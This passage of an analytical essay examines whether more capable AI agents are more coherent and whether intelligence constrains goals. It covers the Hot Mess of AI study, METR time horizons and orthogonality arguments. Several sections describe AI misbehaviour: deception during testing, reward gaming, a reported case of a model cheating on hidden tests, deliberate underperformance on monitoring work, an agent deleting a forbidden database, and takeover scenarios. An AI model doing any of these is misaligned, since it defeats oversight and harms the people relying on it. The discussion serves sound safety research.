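The reasoner does learn useful things. Suppose a slow program takes a number and produces either 0 or 1. Before running the program on a given number, a reasoner might be almost certain that it produces 0 and also almost certain that it produces 1, though both claims cannot be true. A trader that noticed this could sell shares in both claims for one number after another, so in the long run the reasoner must price such pairs sensibly before it knows the answers. Similarly, if no fast method can predict distant digits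 of π, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% that such a digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, does not decide what to think about, and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities.

No agent of finite intelligence can reach the full coherence that the limit requires. Suppose a program could assign fully coherent credences to every statement of arithmetic. It would give credence 1 to every statement provable in arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one, so a program could separate the two groups by checking whether each credence was above one half. Logicians have proved that no program can separate them. Any computable agent with a credence in every arithmetical statement is therefore incoherent somewhere, however intelligent it is.

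The criterion also takes no account of how much computation the reasoner uses. It requires the reasoner to eventually stop losing even a hundredth of a cent a day, a loss that a resource-rational agent would accept.

### Whether intelligence makes consistency cheaper

People who expect advanced agents to be coherent can reply that intelligence reduces the resources needed to be consistent. If a more capable agent could check a trade using 0.005 units instead of 0.05, checking all 1,000 trades would use 5 units. The quick rule would still lose 20, so the agent should check every trade even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

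However, a more capable agent will probably have more beliefs to check. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Her 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, she would need about 156 eight-hour days to check them all (the paper's figure of over six years is a mistake). The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of beliefs, so an agent with ten times as many beliefs would need about ten times as long, even if it checked each pair ten times faster.

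Checking pairs would not be enough either. The writer whose book makes 300 claims has 301 beliefs, counting the one in the preface, and if the claims are logically independent, any 300 of the 301 are consistent. He will find the conflict only if he considers them all at once, and Cherniak's truth table shows how quickly such an exhaustive search becomes impossible.

An agent rarely needs to check everything it believes, though. If 60 beliefs bear on a decision, they form only 1,770 pairs, which a person could check in half an hour and a computer almost instantly. Arkes and colleagues object that the agent must first find out which beliefs are relevant. But that takes only one pass through its 3,000 beliefs, which is far less work than checking all 4.5 million pairs.

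Harder questions raise a more difficult problem. An ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd digit of π very quickly, so a capable machine has little reason to be unsure of it. But if the machine also considers the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, it can probably do no better than give each possible digit a credence of 10%, although full coherence would require it to be certain of the right one. The reply therefore works best for a fixed set of questions. A more capable agent should be more consistent than a weaker one about the prices and routes that both deal with every day, provided that mistakes about them have bad consequences. It may still have more inconsistencies in total, many of them about questions the weaker agent never considered.

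The harm these remaining inconsistencies do depends on who else can find them. Being unsure of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is harmless as long as nobody who knows it offers a bet. An agent much more capable than everyone it deals with can therefore be quite incoherent and lose little. Incoherence does more harm among equals, because plentiful computing power helps an agent's rivals search for its mistakes as well as helping the agent check its own beliefs.

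## The view that more intelligent systems are less coherent

A more capable agent may handle each choice better but also have more beliefs, goals and plans to keep consistent. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspects that such agents usually end up less coherent as a result, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. His main example is people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet but have conflicting, changing goals and often sabotage themselves.

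Sohl-Dickstein was responding to the worry that a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it so single-mindedly that it took over the world along the way. This worry depends on the machine being "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or institution. He thinks that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint that gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. If he is right, AI failures should look more like industrial accidents than takeovers. They should also be less surprising, because an erratic system is erratic throughout its development, while a coherent one with the wrong goal may seem cooperative until its goal conflicts with ours.

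### A survey of 60 entities

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. When he averaged the rankings, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other. This was true of living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

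Rankings like these record only the relative judgments of informed people. They can show that people consider a crow less coherent than a sea anemone, but not how coherent either is. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, and that we understand less of what they do.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined three ideas: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining mess. A woman who divides her time sensibly between her children, her research and her garden does not undermine herself, and she could satisfy every axiom of expected utility, because one utility function can cover all three. But a rater looking for one simple goal would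 probably rank her as less coherent than a thermostat.

Sohl-Dickstein asked the people ranking intelligence to judge an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity uses it. A brilliant person who never finishes anything could therefore rank very high. This measure leaves out much of what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is skill at choosing means to ends, so the survey provides little evidence about whether agents that are good at getting what they want are incoherent.

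A less coherent agent can also be more effective. People may well be less coherent than mosquitoes, for example, but they can drain the swamps where mosquitoes breed. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent that applies 90% of its 10 units of capability has 9 units working toward its goals, while an agent that applies half of its 100 units has 50.

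### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided the models' errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions, divided by the total error. In the table, the right answer is always 1.

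| Model's answers | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 nine times in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

A model that always answers 0.5 misses by the same amount every time, so all of its error is bias. A model that answers 0 or 1 at random has the same average answer, so it has the same bias, plus an equal amount of variance. The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence because its few errors depart from its usual answers. If every answer is 0 or 1, error-incoherence on a single question equals the model's chance of answering correctly.

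The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all advanced models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, so some of the variance comes from sensitivity to the prompt, not just chance. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions used the probabilities a model gave to the options, and squared error produced similar results. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

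### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. *The Hot Mess of AI* describes this as its most robust finding. The pattern could arise partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. The paper therefore also compares attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with attempts that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

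Two equally accurate models can differ in how much their errors vary, because there are several ways to be wrong. Suppose the right answer is A and each model chooses it half the time. If one model always picks B when it is wrong, half of its squared error is variance. If the other spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D, two-thirds of its squared error is variance.

This also suggests another explanation for the result, which some readers of the paper have raised. A question may have one tempting wrong answer that a model can reach in a few steps, and others that it can reach only by a long chain of plausible reasoning. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of how the question is built, even if longer reasoning did not itself make the model less consistent.

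A better test is to make the same model think for longer. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is clearly correlated with scattered errors in these experiments, but the evidence that one causes the other is weak.

Averaging several attempts made errors less scattered. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that answers 0 or 1 at random, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.05, and error-incoherence from a half to a sixth. This works for exam questions, but an agent cannot average actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

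### Larger models

The researchers used the Qwen3 family, whose models have up to 32 billion parameters, to study the effect of size. They sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better on every group of questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

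Greater accuracy alone could produce both trends. Suppose a small model answers each hard question correctly 10% of the time and a large one does so 50% of the time. With right-or-wrong scoring, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. Now suppose there are 100 easy questions, two of which have mistakes in the answer key, so both models are always marked wrong on them. If the small model is right 90% of the time on the other 98 and the large one 99% of the time, error-incoherence falls from about 75% to about 33%. Both changes result from the large model's greater accuracy and require no assumption about how steadily it pursues a goal.

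A more direct test involved small models that the researchers trained themselves. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical bowl by repeatedly stepping downhill, and trained models of different sizes to imitate its steps. The function was:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point, and A sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which makes the descent harder. After training, each model had to continue from the points it had reached itself, so early mistakes affected later steps. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that as models grow, they learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

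*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, disputes this reading. RobertM argues that the small models got stuck because they could not follow the path, not because they were heading for a different point, so a fall in this bias does not show how quickly a model would lose a wrong goal. RobertM adds that the results overall lean towards lower error-incoherence in larger models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

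*The Hot Mess of AI* now describes the relation between intelligence and the incoherence of errors as inconsistent, which is fair. That inconsistency casts doubt on the idea that scale alone will make errors systematic, but it does not support the stronger 2023 hypothesis that coherence declines as intelligence rises.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. A complex system could change over time in many ways, and it would steadily pursue one goal in only a tiny fraction of them. RobertM replies that the same is true of writing grammatical English, yet training has produced systems that do it. The researchers accept this, but say they are asking which comes first as models improve, having the right goal or pursuing a goal reliably. The theoretical argument does not show which comes first.

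### Whether scattered errors are incoherence

RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is hardly ever wrong, but its error-incoherence is close to 100% because almost all of its error is variance. That high score would not reassure anyone worried about how well the model could carry out a plan.

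Varied behaviour can also be the best way to reach a goal. In rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, a good player chooses at random so that the opponent cannot predict her next move. Her moves and results differ from game to game, although she always wants to win.

In response, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", but the current version uses "error-incoherence". The new name more clearly separates the measure from the axioms of choice and the probability laws, neither of which the experiments tested.

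RobertM also objects that the paper neglects AI systems that deceive their developers. An AI that behaved well in tests so that people would deploy it might make only scattered errors on these benchmarks, whatever it planned to do later. The researchers answer that deception would count as bias, since the AI would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. That is true under their definition, but developers would see the bias only if their tests included a situation where the AI acted on its plan.

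Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. Suppose someone tells a coding agent not to touch a company's live database, and several hours later the agent deletes it. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, in which case repeating it just before the decision should help. Or it may have remembered the instruction but never checked which database it was connected to, in which case it needs to learn when to check. It may also have knowingly deleted the live database because it gave priority to finishing the job. Any of these could happen on some attempts and not on others, so all of them can add to variance, but only the last is a problem with the agent's goals.

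### When the training goal is wrong

The researchers acknowledge a limit that matters a great deal for AI safety. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what its training rewards and what its developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had well-defined right answers. But they worry that where developers specify the goal badly, this gap could become the main source of error, since greater capability would shrink the others.

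For example, suppose a company rewards a delivery agent for every parcel that it marks as delivered on time. A weak agent makes assorted mistakes. A very capable one learns to always mark every parcel as delivered on time. Although it leaves the parcels in the warehouse, its variance is close to zero, and so is the gap between its behaviour and its reward.

Something like this already happens in tests of coding agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reports detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR cautions that the prompts used in testing can affect how often models cheat. Even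 so, the cheating was not random, because it raised the model's score, as we would expect if the model had learned to pursue the score instead of the task.

### Agents that can do a week's work

*The Hot Mess of AI* tested models from 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes in about half of its attempts. It reflects the tasks' difficulty, not how long the agent spends on them.

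METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 the estimates were about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

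The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR's older set of tasks contained few long ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that plausible errors in the human times move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3 but change the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

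Even with these uncertainties, the change is too large to fit well with the idea that smarter systems are worse at staying on task. If each hour's worth of human work carried the same independent risk of an uncorrected mistake, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would imply a risk of about 26% per hour, and a horizon of 40 hours would imply a risk of less than 2%. An agent can do a week's work only if it rarely loses track of what it is doing, or notices when it has.

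The gains are compatible with the narrower claim about error-incoherence. A model can fail much less often while a larger share of its remaining failures varies from one attempt to the next. METR's published horizons do not measure whether the share of varying or consistent failures is growing. But METR does report that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we score each attempt as 1 for success and 0 for failure, variance can account for at most about 17% of the error, whatever the success rates on the mixed tasks.

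Most of GPT-5's error on those tasks was therefore consistent. On the tasks it always failed, it more likely lacked a required skill than pursued a goal of its own. Inability can look like bias, as RobertM also found with the imitation optimisers. Two failed attempts may also differ in ways that a pass-or-fail score does not record, such as which parts of a program they broke.

The gains are also uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is easier to apply in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Models may therefore pursue goals steadily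 in software partly because they were trained on similar tasks, and may not do so in work that is harder to score.

### Consistency on easy questions

Models that can do a week of programming still make mistakes that surprise people. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models on them.

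The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%.

Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. A lower score under a stricter rule therefore shows how unreliable a model with a high average can be, not that the model has become less coherent. That unreliability matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised.

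The differences between models are more relevant to the hot mess theory. Kelly and colleagues compare 12 models, each of which could solve at least 98.5% of the families when allowed several attempts. The models' strict scores range from 18.6% to 92.4%, and the five models that did best on a single try all scored above 80%. So stronger models seem to be more consistent on easy questions, as the larger Qwen3 models were.

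However, the exam tests little that resembles the pursuit of goals. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture may still have coherent preferences. The researchers also built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy tasks.

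### Failures that depend on what the work is for

Failures that look random could also follow a pattern. Suppose training leaves a model averse to one kind of work, such as building tools to monitor other AI systems, and it does that work badly without disclosing it. It completes 60% of its other coding tasks, but only 40% of equally difficult tasks of that kind.

Seen alone, the model's results on the monitoring tasks would look like ordinary unreliability, because it completes some and fails the rest. If its chance of success is 40% on each, right-or-wrong scoring gives an error-incoherence of 40%, even though the extra failures all serve one aim. Error-incoherence on the other tasks would be 60%, but the difference would not reveal that aim, because it would also be lower on the monitoring tasks if they were simply harder.

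To find the pattern, researchers would have to give the model the same tasks with different stated purposes and compare how often it succeeds.

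## Whether rationality limits the goals an intelligent agent can have

The delivery agent that marks parcels as delivered without delivering them can be perfectly coherent. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that a more intelligent agent would see that this goal is pointless and drop it. Bostrom holds that an agent could in theory have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent it is. For example, a brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

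### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom writes "more or less" because he accepts some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself. He adds in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system the goal they wanted.

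The thesis resembles a view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, explains Hume's reasoning. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be true or false, and a reason for a belief is whatever counts in favour of its truth. Wanting something for its own sake does not represent the world, so it cannot be true or false, and there can be no reasons for or against it. Hume therefore thought it "not contrary to reason" to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

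If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own, the agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire such beliefs, or might work so differently from people that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

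The orthogonality thesis relies on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, which does not include sensitivity to moral reasons. Someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgment about what is worth wanting will reject the thesis, but will then need another word for the ability that makes an agent powerful.

### Coherent agents with opposite goals

The axioms of expected utility do not favour one goal over another. Suppose a doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible. One drug will certainly cure 10 people, and another has a 50% chance of curing 30 and otherwise cures nobody. She can expect 10 cures from the safe drug and 15 from the risky one, so she picks the risky one. A poisoner who wants as few cures as possible would do the same arithmetic and pick the safe drug, and neither of them would violate any axiom.

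Reversing all of a coherent agent's preferences produces another coherent agent. The new agent still ranks every pair of options, so its preferences are complete. If the old agent ranked A above B and B above C, the new one ranks C above B and B above A, so its preferences are still transitive. If the old agent was indifferent between a middling option and a gamble over a better and a worse one, the new agent is too, so its preferences are still continuous. And if a part that two gambles share made no difference to how the old agent ranked them, it makes no difference to the new one, so independence still holds. Mathematically, the reversal multiplies the utility function by −1. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) mentions an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a thoroughly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

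The axioms restrict how an agent weighs its goals against each other. Someone who wants a second candy bar but would refuse even the tiniest risk of death to get it violates continuity. But she could satisfy the axiom and still want both life and candy by giving her life an enormous but finite weight.

### Armstrong's argument that such agents could exist

Bostrom's Oxford colleague Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that it is possible to build a coherent agent with a strange goal. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He sets those aside, along with goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any other goal.

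He begins with Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, which works with any reward signal, so we could reward it for anything we can measure, such as the number of paperclips in the world. We can imagine asking an agent like it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many paperclips as possible. Because the agent is so intelligent, the machine should be very effective. No computer could run AIXI, but the argument depends only on the machine being possible.

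Anyone who rejects this conclusion must think that there is some goal no machine could pursue effectively. Armstrong argues that a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine would then have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. Neither evolutionary pressure nor any kind of training by reward could produce one. Even a society that pursued the goal itself would have to fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

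The thought experiment doesn't prove that an effective machine exists, since even a perfect designer can find only the best design there is, and a critic may think that design is poor. But Armstrong does show how much the critic has to believe. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made as many paperclips as they could, people would presumably get very good at making them. The critic has to believe that no machine could do the same, and it is hard to see why that would be true.

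Armstrong's argument is less informative about the systems people will actually build. If an AI had an explicit utility function, its designers could replace it without changing the planning software. He acknowledges that neural networks don't have one. For such systems he relies partly on the variety of human goals, arguing that people who could build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal a human has ever had, however bizarre. He says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

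### Possible goals and likely goals

A goal can be possible for an intelligent agent without being likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, says people often confuse possibility with likelihood. In a small poll about what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The essay argues that Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers support only the claim about possibility and show almost nothing about how likely AI is to have bad goals.

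Even if intelligence and goals were statistically independent, most powerful systems might have good goals. If 95% of weak systems and 95% of powerful ones had the goals their developers intended, a system's power would be no evidence about its goals, which would probably be fine. Concluding that they are probably bad requires an assumption about how AI systems get their goals, for example that training selects them almost at random from a huge range of mostly harmful ones. Developers try to give systems goals from a small part of that range, though they may fail.

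The essay suggests reasons why intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that people can live with, so most AI will be like that if it is not much harder to build than other kinds. It might also be impossible to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal like counting sand than humanlike values. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about what is easy to build, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

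### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Philosophers who think goals themselves can be irrational often cite Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In Parfit's version, the man does care about the pain once Tuesday arrives. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such a person Hortense and describes how much trouble this pattern of concern would cause her. As Petersen recounts, Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will know about the thugs and try to escape them.

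Hortense can also lose money. Suppose she has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Sunday she pays $10 to replace it with an agonising one on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she pays $10 to change it back. She ends up with the operation she started with and $20 less. This gives her a reason to make her preferences consistent over time. But she could do that by starting to care about pain on future Tuesdays or by ceasing to care about Tuesday pain even while she feels it. Either change would stop the losses, so they do not show which is sensible.

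Street also imagines Indy, who becomes as detached from pain every Tuesday as a Buddhist monk. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that Indy seems fairly reasonable only because he does not really suffer on Tuesdays. Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday when he will be brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday. If Indy picks the Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

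Most people would probably agree with Chappell that it is irrational to ignore pain just because it falls on a Tuesday. But someone who did so could satisfy every coherence axiom, because his utility function could count all pains except those on Tuesdays, and he could also be an excellent planner. The example supports the view that some goals are irrational, but it gives no reason to think that an agent would lose them by becoming more coherent or better at planning.

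### Agents that have to work out their goals

Petersen thinks intelligence and goals are harder to separate when the goals are complicated. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to answer some itself.

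This leads to a dilemma that Petersen traces to Hume. If the AI revises its final goal to meet some further standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. Without such a standard, the revision is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the AI look for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks coherence can guide this search without being a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what a happy life would be for them.

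He then argues that the search would lead the AI toward ethics:

1. A coherent plan depends on the agent's future selves carrying it out, so the agent must treat them as partners. Hortense fails to do this.
2. People can easily copy and alter software, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a descendant that shares its goals.
3. The AI is itself a kind of descendant of its designers. Their goals therefore matter to its own, and it will see that they wanted useful paperclips.
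4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either. The AI will end up looking for goals that cohere with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from descendants to designers is doubtful. A baker can coherently want her daughter to take over the shop even if she ignored her own parents' wish that she become a lawyer. An AI could similarly try to control its successors while treating its designers' wishes as mere facts about the world. The last step has the same problem, because an agent can know what everyone wants without wanting it too. An AI whose goal was to do what its designers meant would have a good reason to find out what they meant, but that reason would come from the goal they had given it.

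Petersen admits that his argument does not cover simple goals that an AI would not need to learn, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. He sees about a 30% chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), he still says it is unclear how any system could learn its final values.

### Smith's ideal agent

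The philosopher Michael Smith tries to derive moral goals from what it is to be an agent. Just as a good toaster toasts well, he says, a good agent is good at knowing the world and getting what it wants. An ideal agent would fully have both abilities and would keep using them in a wide range of circumstances, whatever it happened to want.

These abilities can conflict. Suppose an agent wants to believe that its business will succeed, whether or not it will. To satisfy this desire, it has to ignore the evidence it must follow to know the world. Its mind would be more coherent if it had an overriding desire not to interfere with its own ability to know things, so Smith concludes that an ideal agent would have this desire. He argues similarly that it would want to protect its future abilities to know things and to get what it wants.

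Smith then extends the argument to other people. An agent controls its present beliefs and desires directly, but it can only influence its future ones, much as it can influence other people's. He sees no deep difference between these two kinds of influence. He concludes that an ideal agent would want to help everyone whose abilities depend on what it does, and not to interfere with them. This would explain why it is wrong for a man to promise to meet a friend at the cinema and then stay at home. The man gives her a false belief, and she wastes an evening acting on it.

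The extension to other people is the hardest part to accept, because an agent needs its own future abilities to carry out its plans but may do better if its rivals lose theirs. Critics have attacked Smith's premises, and *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* offers a limited defence of them. The philosopher David Enoch, who examines Smith's theory in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, objects more generally to theories of this kind. Even if certain desires are part of being an agent, someone can ask why she should be an agent and not a "shmagent", who is much the same but lacks those desires. This matters for predictions about AI, because a shmagent could be just as good at getting what it wants.

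In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls the argument of his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* a dead end, but still holds that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements. But an agent can ignore a requirement it is subject to. Even if every ideal agent wanted to help people, a highly intelligent agent might be far from ideal.

### Whether knowing what is right would motivate an AI

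Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths. Some philosophers also accept internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) discusses an argument that combines the two views. If people can discover moral truths, a superintelligent AI would know them, and if internalism is true, the AI would want to do what is right.

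In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can outweigh the motivation. A superintelligent AI might not be normal in the relevant way, or might have a stronger conflicting goal.

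Dung argues that even if the strong version of internalism were true, it would not ensure that an AI behaves well. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, but never feel any motivation to do what is right. Strong internalists can accept that such people exist, while denying that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what is right, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. If an AI told us that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could likewise say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

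A realist could reply that this AI would lack moral knowledge, a strange gap in a mind that surpasses ours in every way. That may be a good reason not to call it superintelligent. But the AI could still predict every moral judgment a wise person would make, so the gap would not make it worse at getting what it wants.

### Müller and Cannon on two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual case for AI risk gets its force from an ambiguity. They reconstruct it like this:

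1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means a general ability like ours, only greater. In the premise about goals, it means skill at achieving whatever goals one has been given. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

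Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A system with only instrumental skill might be like a chess program, which plays superbly but knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But people who can think beyond a game can also ask whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could realise it must stay on to win could not also realise that some things are more important than winning.

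Dung replies that an agent whose only final goal is winning could still reason about ethics, and might even write the best ethics papers in the world. But it would have no motive to act on what it writes, or to replace its goal with a better one. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, and it allows intelligence to include moral reasoning. Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" in the same broad sense.

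Müller and Cannon consider a similar reply and say it would need a substantial defence. They also point out that people reflect on their goals and change them. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is unconvincing, because some hunger strikers starve themselves to death for a cause.

Dung also makes a better suggestion, that reinforcement learning may set an AI's goals independently of its reasoning, in a way that has no close parallel in people. Developers can train a system to do well by almost any reward function, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go in circles forever because that earns points. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. If only some rewards could, general intelligence would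 come with some goals more often than others.

The moral arguments give some reason to expect a very capable AI to understand ethics, and to revise its goals if they are vague or conflicting, as people's often are. But they do not show that the revised goals would be good. The case for AI risk also requires only a weaker premise about goals, namely that some of the superintelligent systems people might build could have harmful ones.

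### Changing goals to win trust

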